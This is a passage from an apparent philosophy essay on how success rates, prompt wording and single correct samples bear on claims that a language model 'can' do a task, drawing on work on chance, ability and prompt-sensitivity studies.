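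Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, defends a general version of this conclusion: in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens, the only objective chances are 0 and 1. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, sets out Schaffer's three main reasons. First, chances should guide belief, but someone who knew the whole past and the laws would be certain of the outcome. Second, an outcome with a nonzero chance should be possible given the past and the laws, and in a deterministic world only one outcome is. Third, chances should follow from the laws, and deterministic laws yield only 0 and 1.

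A computer is only a small part of the world, but the same reasoning applies to it. Suppose the next seed leads the model to answer 398. Someone who knew the seed could run the calculation in advance and be certain the answer would be wrong.

Glynn replies that chance is relative to a level of description. If two pea plants each carry one round and one wrinkled version of the gene for shape, and one yellow and one green version of the gene for colour, the laws of genetics give each offspring a 25% chance of having two matching versions of each gene. These laws could be true even if every particle in the plants behaved deterministically, since many arrangements of particles count as the same kind of cross. Similarly, many random seeds are compatible with "this model received this prompt at this temperature", and at that level of description the chance of a correct answer is 0.4.

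Eagle (2011), in *Deterministic Chance*, reaches a similar view through the word "can". He thinks it is contradictory to say that a coin can land heads but has no chance of doing so, and he proposes that something has a chance above zero if and only if it can happen. What can happen depends on what we hold fixed. In an example from David Lewis, a man who has never studied Finnish can speak it given his larynx, but not given his education. Similarly, a model can answer 408 given the prompt and the temperature, but perhaps not given the seed as well. Eagle offers the principle as a simplified version of the truth. It only separates a chance of zero from a chance above zero, so we can't use it to decide whether 0.4 is enough for what testers mean by "can".

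Schaffer would call these probabilities a measure of our ignorance, but they would not be arbitrary. Myrvold (2010), in *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances*, describes a kind of chance that is compatible with deterministic laws, building on what Henri Poincaré called the method of arbitrary functions. On a roulette wheel, for example, tiny differences in the push decide between red and black, so almost any spread of pushes gives about the same proportion of each. Similarly, with a good generator, almost any way of choosing seeds that ignores the answers they lead to will give about the same success rate. Testers can therefore measure the rate without settling whether it is a chance in Schaffer's sense.

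Testers have to vary the seed between runs. If a tester sends the same prompt a thousand times with the same seed, she may get the same reply each time. The observed success rate is then 0 or 1, because she has in effect drawn one sample.

### The dart machine

In *Ability, control, and chance*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes a machine that throws a dart when someone presses a button. A pseudo-random generator sets the direction, and we happen to know that the next dart would hit the bull's eye. Bob could press the button. Schwarz thinks that Bob can hit the bull's eye, even though he would miss it in almost all similar situations.

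Schwarz then imagines that the machine is genuinely indeterministic and that Bob does not press the button. On Schwarz's account, someone can do a thing if he does it in at least one possible situation compatible with the relevant circumstances, so Bob can still hit the bull's eye. But Schwarz worries that this may be wrong, because nothing Bob could do would amount to hitting it. If Bob pressed the button, he might hit it, but he would more likely miss.

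His account similarly implies that a program that prints random symbols can print an English translation of *War and Peace*. He considers excluding remarkable events of low probability, but finds this no better, because the machine could then hit any unremarkable spot on the wall but not the bull's eye.

The two machines may have exactly the same success rate, but only the first has a present state that determines its next throw. If we hold that state fixed, Bob can hit the bull's eye now and may be unable to a moment later, although nobody has changed the machine's design. That is reasonable to say about one throw, but people who test models want to make claims about replies to future users, and nobody knows the seeds for those replies. For that purpose they should not hold the seed fixed, and the difference between the two machines no longer matters.

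### What belongs to the set-up

A person's chance of living to 80 seems to depend on whether we consider him as a man, as a non-smoker or as a philosophy professor. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it is a standard objection to frequency views. Propensity theorists face a version of it, since they have to say which features belong to the set-up. For a model, they can't include every cause of the outcome, because the seed is one of the causes. In the earlier example, the model answers 17 × 24 either by splitting the problem into parts or by stating a product straight away. The table shows how its chance of a correct answer depends on what we hold fixed.

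| What we hold fixed | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Model, settings and prompt | 0.4 |
| The same, and the reply has begun by splitting the problem | 0.7 |
| The same, but the reply has begun by stating a product | 0.1 |
| Model, settings, prompt and seed | 0 or 1 |
| Model and settings only | none, until someone gives weights to the prompts |

Each row is correct for its own set-up, and which one matters depends on the claim. Predicting what will happen when a user sends this prompt requires the first row, because the user chooses the prompt, the company usually chooses the settings, and neither normally chooses the seed. "The model has a success rate of 0.4" is therefore incomplete without the prompt and the settings, whether or not we count the sampling method as part of the model.

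However, the full set of success rates, one for each combination of prompt and settings, does belong to the model alone. The model's design and training determine these rates, much as a die's shape and weight determine its chances for each way of throwing it. A test measures only a few of them. The frequency in a test is evidence about one of these rates only if the model, prompt and settings stayed the same throughout. If a company updates a model halfway through a test without changing the model's name, the final percentage mixes two rates.

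### The other meaning of "propensity"

People who test AI systems also distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its "propensity", which is what it is inclined to do. A model might write working malicious software in 90% of samples when a tester asks for it and presses it to try hard, but almost never do so when a user asks for help with an ordinary program. A tester would say it has the capability but a low propensity.

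Both figures are propensities in Popper's sense, meaning tendencies of a set-up to produce a result. In one set-up the tester tries to bring out the behaviour, and in the other the tester tries to reproduce normal use. A low rate in normal use is therefore poor evidence that a model can't do something, and a high rate when the tester is trying to bring out the behaviour is poor evidence that the model will do it unasked.

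## Which prompts should count, and how much?

A success rate measures how often a model succeeds on one prompt under fixed settings. People usually want to know whether the model can do a task, such as converting units or explaining a contract, and there are countless ways to ask for either. Anyone who combines many success rates into a single claim about a task has to decide which prompts count and how much weight to give each.

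### Two models and two wordings

Suppose people ask two models about doses of medicine, sometimes in plain wording and sometimes in technical wording. Model C succeeds 90% of the time on plain wording and 20% of the time on technical wording. Model D succeeds 60% of the time on both. If 80% of the prompts are plain, C's pooled success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and D's is 0.60. If only half are plain, C's rate falls to 0.55 and D's stays at 0.60. The two rates are equal when about 57% of the prompts are plain.

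A helpline for patients has reason to prefer C, while a company that sells software to pharmacists may have reason to prefer D. Neither is wrong about the models, and further testing of C or D would not make them agree.

Weights matter here because each model is better on one of the wordings. A model that succeeded 70% of the time on both would beat D whatever the weights. Similarly, if a champagne glass breaks in every fall that breaks a tumbler and in many others, we can call it more fragile without deciding how to count falls.

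### Counting every prompt once

The proportional account makes a disposition depend on a proportion of cases, so it needs a way to measure that proportion. The simplest way is to count every possible prompt once. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. Almost all of them are gibberish, and almost all the others have nothing to do with medicine, so we would learn almost nothing about how the model handles doses from a success rate over the whole set. A tester has to pick out the relevant prompts first, and that takes judgement. A question with three spelling mistakes probably counts, but it is less clear whether a question in Welsh does, or one that leaves out the patient's weight.

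Suppose the tester has decided which prompts are relevant and, having no reason to favour any of them, weights them equally. This applies the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to think one more likely than another. The problem is that the principle's results depend on how we describe the possibilities.

Manley and Wasserman worried that counting can't give a proportion of the infinitely many ways to drop a glass, and they hoped that physics might supply a measure. Physics supplies several, and they can give different proportions. For example, if a glass breaks whenever it falls more than one metre, and we weight all heights up to four metres equally, it breaks in 75% of falls. If we weight all landing speeds equally instead, it breaks in only 50% of the same falls, because an object that falls one metre lands at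 half the speed of one that falls four, ignoring air resistance.

The same problem arises with wordings, where no physical quantity is involved. Three testers can use the same success rates for model C, 0.9 on plain questions about doses and 0.2 on technical ones, give every kind of question equal weight, and still get different overall rates. The first tester divides the questions into plain and technical and gets 0.55. The second splits the technical questions into those in words and those in symbols, and gets (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.43. The third splits the plain questions into chatty, polite and terse, keeps the technical ones as a single kind, and gets about 0.73, which puts C well ahead of D.

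Weighting each string instead by the probability that some language model gives it would get rid of the gibberish, but the weights would depend on which model the tester chose and on its training text, much of which has little in common with what people ask. So it seems that the weights have to come from the purpose of the claim, and testers have used at least five sets of prompts for different purposes.

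### The prompts people send

If the claim is about what a model can do in use, it is natural to weight each prompt by how often people send it. The pooled success rate then predicts the share of replies that will be right. It also doesn't depend on how a tester divides the wordings into kinds. If technical prompts make up 20% of the traffic and a tester splits them into two kinds, the weights of the two kinds still add up to 20%.

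How often users send a given prompt varies between groups, and the companies that have this data seldom publish it. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. A question about an overdose may be one prompt in ten thousand and still matter more than all the others combined.

The weights on prompts can also shift in response to the model. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, notes that we take more care not to hit a vase than not to move it somewhere warmer or colder, because we know it would break if someone hit it. Users of model C may likewise learn that technical wording often fails and use it less. If the share of technical prompts falls from 50% to 10%, C's success rate in use rises from 0.55 to 0.83. Users benefit from this change, but the model has not improved, since its success rate on each prompt is the same as before.

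Records of use also don't separate the effect of wording from the effect of difficulty. Pharmacists who write in technical language may ask harder questions than patients do, so C's poor results on their prompts could be due to the difficulty of the questions. To find out, a tester has to ask the same questions in different wordings.

### One standard template

Most tests use a single template, with fixed wording and layout and a gap for each question, which avoids having to decide how to weight different prompts. This is cheap to run and easy to repeat, and every model gets the same input. Strictly, the score supports only the claim that the model can do the task when asked in this way. It supports a broader claim if other reasonable templates would give much the same score.

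Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much a model's accuracy changes when only the layout of the prompt changes. They used 53 tasks in which a model picks from a short list of possible answers. They varied the capitalization of labels such as "Passage", the punctuation after a label, the spacing between parts, and whether the options had letters or Roman numerals. For each task they drew ten layouts at random, showed the model one or five worked examples before each question, and estimated the gap in accuracy between the best layout and the worst.

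The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, but the gap exceeded 70 points on several tasks and was largest, at 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. In a run with more layouts, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, widely used at the time, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56. Larger models and models with extra training to follow instructions also had substantial gaps.

Random sampling does not explain these gaps, because Sclar and colleagues did not sample replies. They counted an answer as right if the model gave the correct option a higher probability than any other listed option. So a change of punctuation altered the model's probabilities enough to change which option ranked highest.

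A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so testers could not easily solve the problem by agreeing on one layout. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different layout. In 76% of those reversals, both differences were statistically significant. A researcher who used only one layout could therefore run a sound statistical test and still reach a conclusion that another layout would reverse.

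*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing models for safety, distinguishes repeatable results, which hold when the same template is run again, from robust results, which hold when the wording, the order of the answers or the worked examples change. A repeatable score can still depend on small formatting details, such as whether the prompt includes a colon.

### Many ways of asking one question

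Vetter describes a dilemma about fragility that testers of AI models also face. If we define fragility as breaking when hit with a hammer, then a glass that shatters when a soprano sings at it has not shown its fragility. If we define it as breaking under any stress, someone could move a vase to a colder room, see that it survives and conclude that it isn't fragile. Similarly, a tester who uses one template ignores everything the model does with other wordings, while a tester who demands success on every wording may ask too much. A middle course is to ask each question in many ways and look at the whole range of scores.

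Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, gave MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to 15 models, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, with 100 prompt templates each. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates differed by about ten points on average for most models. Averaged over all the subjects, the gaps were relatively small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first whichever template they used. For most models, no set of templates consistently did best across subjects, so the effects of a template probably cancelled out in the average. The choice of template is therefore a bigger concern for a model's score in law alone than for its average over all 57 subjects.

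A full test of this kind requires 1.4 million replies from each model. To avoid most of that cost, Maia Polo and colleagues collect a small sample of replies and estimate the rest with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ stands for how well a template works and β for how hard a question is. If θ equals β, the probability is 50%, and if θ is larger by 1, it is about 73%. The estimates came close to the true range of scores for the cost of two to four ordinary tests. The formula gives each template a single number, however. A template that does better on one question must then do better on every question in the same subject, so the formula cannot describe a template that helps with dates and hurts with causes.

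Maia Polo and colleagues then summarise the range of scores by its quantiles. The score that only 5% of templates fall below indicates what someone who knows nothing about writing prompts might get. The median represents typical performance, and the score that only 5% of templates exceed represents what an expert can achieve. I find this more informative than an average, but it still gives every template equal weight, and they leave open how to choose the templates.

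Another of their experiments shows how much can depend on that choice. They wanted 100 versions of the instructions for GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that was judging other models' answers. They had ChatGPT write 10,000 versions and deleted those that were too similar to one another. After this kind of filtering, a common phrasing with hundreds of slight variants may count no more than a rare phrasing with none. The result also depends on how one measures similarity. The judge was comparing four models of similar quality, and their ranking changed in 36% of the versions.

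Paraphrases also raise the question of when two prompts mean the same thing. Sclar and colleagues kept the wording fixed, which excludes most of the ways people's questions differ. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) uses a much looser standard, treating multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open versions of a question as matched in meaning. Yet recognising an answer in a list is often easier than producing it, and random guessing gets about half of true-or-false questions right. The desktop agent that did better when researchers spelled out what would count as success is a harder case, because one could say that it received either the same tasks in clearer words or slightly different tasks.

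### The best prompt and the worst

A Frenchwoman who fails a sum because it was read to her in Finnish can still do the sum. We usually judge what people can do by asking them questions they understand, and treating models the same way leads to testing them with the best prompt anyone can find. Success on such a test supports the claim that a model can do the task if asked well. That is the sensible claim for a safety tester to examine, since a person who wants to misuse a model will keep rewording the request until something works.

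Scoring a model by its best prompt also has the advantage of needing no weights, and splitting one kind of wording into two with the same success rate doesn't change the score. But there still has to be a limit on which prompts to allow, because a prompt can contain the answer. The score also depends on how hard people have looked for a good prompt, and an afternoon of failed attempts is weak evidence that none exists. A developer who spends a month on prompts for its own model and an hour on prompts for a rival's will probably find that its own model is better. If the search and the final test use the same questions, part of the winning score is luck, so the tester should try the winning prompt on new questions.

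Testing with the worst prompt supports the claim that the model can do the task however someone asks. A company whose customers have never thought about prompts would want this to be true. This method also needs no weights, but it matters even more which prompts are allowed. If all prompts are allowed, the worst might tell the model to give the same reply to everything, and then no model would count as able to do the task. Sclar and colleagues therefore tested only layouts that an ordinary user might plausibly choose. Even within such limits, adding a prompt to the set can lower the worst score but never raise it, so two worst scores are comparable only if they come from the same set.

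Bad wordings are hard to spot in advance, so testers can't save effort by trying only the ones that look bad. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes tests of models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families with differently worded prompts that meant the same thing. Even the strong models did much worse on their worst prompts, and it was often impossible to predict which prompts those would be.

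The table applies these choices to the two models, with plain and technical wording as the only options.

| Prompts that count | Claim they support | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those people send (80% plain) | can in use | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| One plain template | can when asked this way | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Both wordings equally | can on average over these wordings | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The best wording | can if asked well | 0.90 | 0.60 |
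| The worst wording | can however asked | 0.20 | 0.60 |

With a required success rate of 50%, model C can do the task in every sense except the last. With a required rate of 80%, C can do it if asked well, but D can't do it even in that sense. A single average would leave out most of what a buyer needs to know, as it did for models A and B, which had equal averages but different patterns across prompts.

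### Has the spread shrunk?

Models have improved a great deal since LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5, so the figures from 2023 may no longer apply. Some evidence suggests that more capable models depend less on layout. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by He and colleagues, who gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same instructions in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML. No format was always best, and the choice of format still affected GPT-4, but less than it affected GPT-3.5.

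However, other evidence from the same period suggests that larger models are not always less sensitive to the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of scores across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 to 0.156, between the 7B and 70B versions of Meta's Llama-2-chat, even though the larger model was better on average. The larger model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart, and it scored about 9% with the worst.

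More recent work still finds this problem. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between worked examples can move accuracy by 30 points. Faghih and colleagues found in 2026 that wording still mattered for Qwen-3 8B, but that is a small model, and nobody seems to have repeated the 53-task test on the strongest models of 2026. A shortage of prompts does not explain the lack of a direct comparison, since *Promptception* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, mentions a dataset with more than 250 million prompt variations.

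A fair comparison would also have to use the same statistic for old and new models. The 76-point gap was the largest on any task, and the median was 7.5, so a new median of 7 would not be a sign of progress. Gaps also shrink when a test becomes too easy. If a model gets almost everything right, the gap will be small whether or not the model has become less sensitive to wording. To find out whether it has, testers would have to use questions that are about as hard for today's models as the old ones were for LLaMA-2.

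I think sensitivity to layout has probably fallen for the best models on easy questions, but we can't assume it has fallen on hard ones. A tester can check her own case by trying several wordings. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers publish the exact template, the sampling settings, the order of the questions, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining the results. Publishing the score for each kind of wording would help even more. Someone who knows that model C scores 0.9 on plain questions and 0.2 on technical ones can work out its success rate for her own users, which she couldn't do from the overall score of 0.76.

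## Does one correct answer show that a model can do the task?

The success rates for the medicine questions came from many answers, but people often claim that a model can do something after seeing it succeed once. For example, a developer may publish one striking proof, or a safety tester may obtain one reply with working instructions for something dangerous. Philosophers of ability have two conflicting principles for judging such cases. One is that doing something shows that you are able to do it, and the other is that you are able to do something only if doing it is under your control.

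### A lucky bullseye

*Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2023) compares the principles using Susie, a young child who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Suppose she tries and hits it. By the first principle, which philosophers call Success, she was able to hit it on that throw. Anyone who denies this has to explain why it sounds absurd to say "Susie might try to hit the bullseye and succeed, but she can't hit it".

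The second principle also has intuitive support. If Susie announces before the throw that she is able to hit the bullseye, few people will agree. She seems to be claiming that the result is up to her, when it isn't.

Anthony Kenny argued against Success in 1976 with a case about cards. In Mandelkern's version, Alice shuffles a standard deck and will draw a card at random. She can win her game with a heart or a club, so she is trying to draw a red card and also trying to draw a black one. If she draws a red card, Success implies that she can draw a red card, and if she draws a black card, it implies that she can draw a black one. She is certain to draw one or the other, so if Success is true, at least one of these claims about what she can do must be true. Kenny thinks both are false, because Alice has no control over the colour.

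The conclusion gets stranger with more possible outcomes. Boylan's *Does Success Entail Ability?* describes a bad darts player who always hits the board somewhere, on a board divided into a million tiny regions. The next dart will land in one of them, so Success implies that there is a particular tiny region the player can hit on this throw, which is hard to believe of a bad player.

This dispute concerns specific abilities, such as the ability to hit the bullseye on this throw. Mandelkern expects everyone to agree that a single success does not establish a general ability, since one bullseye does not show that Susie can hit bullseyes in general. Most claims about what models can do are general, such as the claim that a model can multiply. One correct product does not establish that claim, whichever principle is right. It is less clear whether one correct sample shows that the model can answer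 that particular prompt.

### Before and after the throw

Boylan thinks the answer depends on when we ask. Once a bad player hits the bullseye by a fluke, we have to concede that he was able to hit it on that throw. Before the throw, we would not say that he can. But it sounds absurd for him to say "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will". These judgements are hard to combine, because "if you can't, you won't" is equivalent to "if you will, you can", as long as every sentence is either true or false.

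Boylan therefore allows some sentences to be indeterminate. "I can hit the bullseye" is true if some action open to me settles that I will hit it, false if every action open to me settles that I will miss, and indeterminate otherwise. The claim is true for an expert with one shot that always works, false for a player for whom any throw would miss the board, and indeterminate for a player whose better throws might or might not hit.

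"If you can't, you won't" then holds, because "you can't" is true only when every option leads to a miss. But "if you will, you can" fails, because a throw may hit even though nothing settled beforehand that it would. Once the dart has landed, the outcome is settled, and Boylan counts the throw as an action that led to a hit, so "he was able to hit it" is true.

On this account, a correct sample shows that the model was able to answer the prompt on that occasion. If its success rate is 0.4, the claim that it can answer the prompt next time is still indeterminate. The claim is just as indeterminate at 0.999, since sending the prompt does not settle the result then either. On Boylan's view, only some of the facts count when we ask what is settled, so he could say that we usually ignore very unlikely outcomes. We would then have to decide how unlikely an outcome must be before we may ignore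 it.

The evidence from the past tense is also open to doubt. "Ginger was able to make the shot" often just means that she made it. Santorio suggests in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* that this use of the past tense may explain the judgements Boylan relies on. If so, people who concede that the lucky player "was able to" hit the bullseye may mean only that he hit it.

### Success that depends on the thrower

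Suppose Ben, a mediocre player, is about to throw a dart, and his friend Camille, a magician, will guide it to the target as soon as it leaves his hand, so he cannot miss. In *Ability as Dependence Modality*, Santorio thinks that, in a clear sense, Ben isn't able to hit the target, because nothing about him makes a difference to the result. He proposes that "S is able to do A" requires both that S could do A and that whether S does A depends on S's own features, given the laws of nature and some background facts.

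He makes this precise with a small causal model, in which each factor is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not:

good throw = min(intention, max(skill, luck))

hit = min(favourable conditions, good throw).

The first line means that a good throw takes an intention to throw and either skill or luck. Suppose the intention and the favourable conditions are both present. If skill is 1, the dart hits whether luck is 1 or 0, so the thrower's own features are enough to determine the result. If skill is 0, the dart hits only if luck is 1. Santorio says that "she is able to hit the target on this throw" and "she is not able to hit the target on this throw" are then both undefined. This fits how people talk about a beginner. It sounds wrong to say that she is able to hit the target, but also wrong to say that she isn't, since she might get lucky.

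Santorio's account also covers things that aren't agents. He points out that we say steel is able to withstand a certain pressure and an algorithm is able to approximate the solutions of an equation. So we can apply the account to a language model without deciding whether the model tries to do anything. The model's parameters take the place of skill, and the random numbers used in sampling take the place of luck. If the model answers correctly on 40% of the possible draws of these numbers, its own features do not determine whether the next answer is right, and on his account the claim that it is able to answer is undefined.

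Background facts can change whether it sounds right to say that someone is able to do something. It is odd to say that Ava is able to win a fair lottery, but this can sound true if only people whose names begin with A may win. Santorio's explanation is that in the second case we take it for granted that her ticket is drawn, and ask whether anything about her would stop her from winning. Someone who says that a model "is able to" find a proof it has found once in a thousand attempts may likewise be taking the lucky attempt for granted, and mean that nothing about the model rules out finding the proof.

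### Knowing which answer to give

In *Ability, control, and chance*, Schwarz separates two readings of "can" using the example of Cyril, who doesn't know the first ten digits of pi. On the weak reading, which Schwarz calls effective, you can do something if there is something you can do that would amount to it. Cyril can recite the digits in this sense, because he can say "three", "one", "four" and so on. On the strong reading, which Schwarz calls transparent, you must also know what you would have to do, so Cyril can't recite them.

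Schwarz accepts that, on the weak reading, even he can beat Magnus Carlsen, long the world's best chess player, because he only has to move the pieces in a certain way. He also thinks that "Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds" was true for years on this reading, although Bolt ran that time only under very specific conditions and could not do so at will. In his view, the control that people expect of ability is part of the strong reading, where it comes from knowledge.

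One correct sample shows that a model can do a task on the weak reading, but on that reading even the program that prints random symbols can translate *War and Peace*. The strong reading would exclude this program, but it may not apply to models. Schwarz thinks that only the weak reading applies to an elevator, because an elevator doesn't know anything. If language models don't know anything either, he can't use the strong reading to separate a good translator from the random program. If they do know things, a tester would need to find out whether the model knew which reply was right, and one correct reply doesn't show that.

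He is unsure about the random program himself, partly because probabilities seem to affect our judgements in a way that his account does not explain. According to quantum mechanics, someone who tries to jump has a tiny chance of rising 30 metres and a tiny chance of not leaving the ground. We don't conclude from the chance of staying on the ground that she can't jump 10 centimetres.

### The chance that Susie is able to hit the bullseye

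Mandelkern once held that ability requires control. In 2017 he, Schultheis and Boylan described a claim of ability as a kind of hypothetical guarantee. He changed his mind because of how people answer questions about probability. If Ginger makes 10% of her free throws, there seems to be a 10% chance that she can make this one. If Mandelkern gets his cat into its carrier on 20% of attempts, there seems to be a 20% chance that he can do it for the next visit to the vet.

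The chance that Susie is able to hit the bullseye seems to be distinct from the chance that she *will* hit it, although both are 0.1% in the original case. Mandelkern separates them by changing the case so that there is only a 50% chance that she throws at all. The chance that she hits the bullseye falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she is able to hit it still seems to be 0.1%. In another case, a coach will choose one of five players at random to take a free throw. Ginger has a 2% chance of making the shot, but the chance that she can make it seems to stay at 10%. If the game is over and we know that she stayed on the bench, the chance that she made it is zero, but the chance that she was able to make it still seems to be 10%. Mandelkern got the same judgements from speakers of Hindi and French, languages whose verb forms distinguish "was able to" from "managed to".

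These answers are hard to explain if ability requires control. We know that Susie has no control over hitting the bullseye, so the chance that she is able to hit it should be zero. Jaster's success view has the same problem if we apply it to a single throw, since a success rate of 0.1% is far below any threshold that people ordinarily use.

The question about Susie sounds fine. If the claim were undefined, as Santorio's view implies, the question should sound faulty, like asking for the chance that a tenant will miss *another* payment when he has never missed one. If we ignore the requirement of dependence and ask only how likely it is that she could hit the bullseye at all, the answer should be close to 100%, and none of these views gives 0.1%.

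Success, the principle that trying and succeeding guarantees that you are able, fits the answers better. If it is true, the chance that you are able can never be lower than the chance that you try and succeed, and it isn't lower in any of Mandelkern's cases. Mandelkern also replies to Kenny that there is a 50% chance that Alice can draw a red card and a 50% chance that she can draw a black one. He thinks we are right not to assert either claim, but only because we don't know which is true.

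In each case, the chance that someone is able to do something equals the chance that she does it, given that she tries. Mandelkern takes this as support for a version of the old view that "Susie is able to hit the bullseye" means roughly "if Susie tries to hit the bullseye, she will". Most people who work on conditionals accept that the probability of a simple "if A, then B" sentence usually equals the probability of B given A. For example, the chance that a fair coin will land heads if someone flips it is 50%.

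The evidence consists of Mandelkern's own judgements and some informal polling. The conditional view also has a difficulty, because people sometimes do a thing only by trying to do something else. A man who tries to breathe normally may fail because he is concentrating on his breathing, yet breathe normally while he plays the piano. Mandelkern therefore prefers the view that you can do something if trying some action open to you would lead to it. The chance that you can do it then depends on how finely we divide the actions. If Louise can buy any one of 1,000 lottery tickets, one of which is the winner, the chance that she can win is 0.1% if we count "buy a ticket" as one action, but 100% if we count each ticket as a separate action.

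The same choice arises for a model. If we treat replying to the prompt as one action, the chance that the model can answer correctly equals its success rate. If we treat each possible reply as a separate action, the chance is 100% for every model whose possible replies include a correct one, so only the first choice is useful for testing.

### A degree of ability or the chance of having one?

If Mandelkern is right, a success rate of 0.4 is the probability that the model is able to answer on its next attempt. On each attempt, the model either has this specific ability or lacks it. Jaster instead treats a success rate as the degree to which an agent has one lasting ability. The two views are compatible if Mandelkern's applies to a single attempt and Jaster's to attempts in general. Mandelkern leaves room for this, because he thinks general abilities very plausibly do involve control.

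A 40% chance of a correct answer can also reflect a tester's ignorance about which model she has. Suppose one tester has model E, which has a success rate of 40% on a certain prompt. Another tester picks a model at random from a group of ten, of which four always answer the prompt correctly and six never do. Both testers have a 40% chance of seeing a correct first answer. If the first answer is correct, the chance of a second correct answer is still 40% for the first tester, but it is 100% for the other, because she must have one of the four models that always answer correctly.

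Testers usually don't know a model's success rate, and the model's answers vary. One correct answer is 400 times as likely from a model with a success rate of 0.4 as from one with a success rate of 0.001, so it should make the higher rate seem much more plausible. But this holds only if the tester would have reported the first answer whatever it was. If a developer draws 1,000 samples and publishes a correct one, that answer does little to distinguish the two models, because a model with a success rate of 0.001 would produce at least one correct answer about 63% of the time.

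### Likely flukes and unlikely skill

Luck doesn't always go with low odds, as Kirley (2022) shows in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*. Suppose you name a number from one to six, roll a die and win unless your number comes up. You will win five times in six, and every win is pure luck. A dancer who has learned a very difficult move may expect to fail at the recital, but if she gets it right, she succeeds through skill, even if she is surprised. Kirley calls a success fluky when luck keeps it from being intentional, and he argues that neither favourable odds nor the agent's own confidence determines whether a success is fluky.

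A success rate measures only a model's odds of success. Philosophers studying what it takes for a machine-learning model to have a capability imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random, with equal probability. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and "408" is one of them, it will begin its reply to 17 × 24 with the right answer once in every 50,000 attempts, on average. Yet UNIFORM seems able to do hardly anything. They therefore require that more reliable success count as stronger evidence of a capability, though for some harmful tasks even a rare success may be worrying.

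On their view, reliability is not enough to show an ability. Suppose someone sorts Ming vases from forgeries by setting aside the battered ones. If the forgeries happen to be the battered ones, he will get every vase right without being able to recognise a forgery. So they add a condition of non-coincidence, under which a success that comes about by accident should not count as evidence of an ability.

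A model can give the right sum without adding. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever she asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. A model that follows the instruction will answer correctly every time. If she instead tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, it will answer 57 about once in eleven attempts, counting both end points. The success rate is near 1 with the first prompt and near 0.09 with the second, but neither rate shows that the model can add.

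### Changing the question

We can tell adding from these other activities by changing the input and checking the output. If a model is adding, its answer should change when we change the numbers and stay the same when we change something irrelevant, such as writing "plus" instead of the plus sign.

| What the model is doing | 24 in place of 23 | "plus" in place of "+" |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | 57 becomes 58 | still 57 |
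| Repeating 57 as instructed | still 57 | still 57 |
| Picking a random number from 50 to 60 | another random number | another random number |

Repeating 57 fails the first check and picking a random number fails the second. The proposed definition of a capability builds on this test. A model can do a task if there are background conditions, such as a prompt format and a sampling method, in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as aimed at the task. A tester discards the outputs that fail the test, then calculates the success rate on the rest. If very few outputs remain, the rate is weak evidence.

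Under this definition, a tester can search for the best prompt, but a success doesn't count if the model copied the answer from the prompt, because copying the answer is not doing the task.

However, the test as stated compares single outputs, which is too strict for a sampled model. A model that does multiply 17 by 24, but gets it right only 40% of the time, will produce two correct answers in a row only 16% of the time, even if the prompt stays the same. The tester could mistake this ordinary variation for sensitivity to an irrelevant change. She should compare many samples before and after each change. If she replaces 24 with 25, the share of 408 answers should fall sharply and the share of 425 answers should rise. If she replaces "×" with "times", the shares should stay about the same.

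Other limits are harder to remove. In translation, nearly every change to the input is relevant, because it changes the correct output. A model that has memorised an answer may still give it when the question is slightly reworded, and it isn't clear how much rewording would rule this out. If two methods give the same outputs on every input, no test of behaviour can distinguish them, so researchers would have to look at the computation inside the model.

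### How many correct answers are lucky?

Multiple-choice tests give the simplest case. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share q of the questions and picks at random among n options on the rest. Its score will be

score = q + (1 − q) / n.

Solving for q gives the usual correction for guessing:

q = (n × score − 1) / (n − 1).

With four options, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores 40% on average, so about half of its correct answers are guesses. The table shows how this share changes with the score and the number of options.

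| Score | Answers known (four options) | Correct answers that are guesses (four options) | Correct answers that are guesses (ten options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| 40% | 20% | 50% | 17% |
| 60% | 47% | 22% | 7% |
| 80% | 73% | 8% | 3% |
| 95% | 93% | 2% | less than 1% |

The correction assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses at random from all four options, which is often false. A model that can rule out two of the options will guess right half the time, so the formula overestimates how many answers it knows. A model with a common misconception may choose a tempting wrong option and score below 25%.

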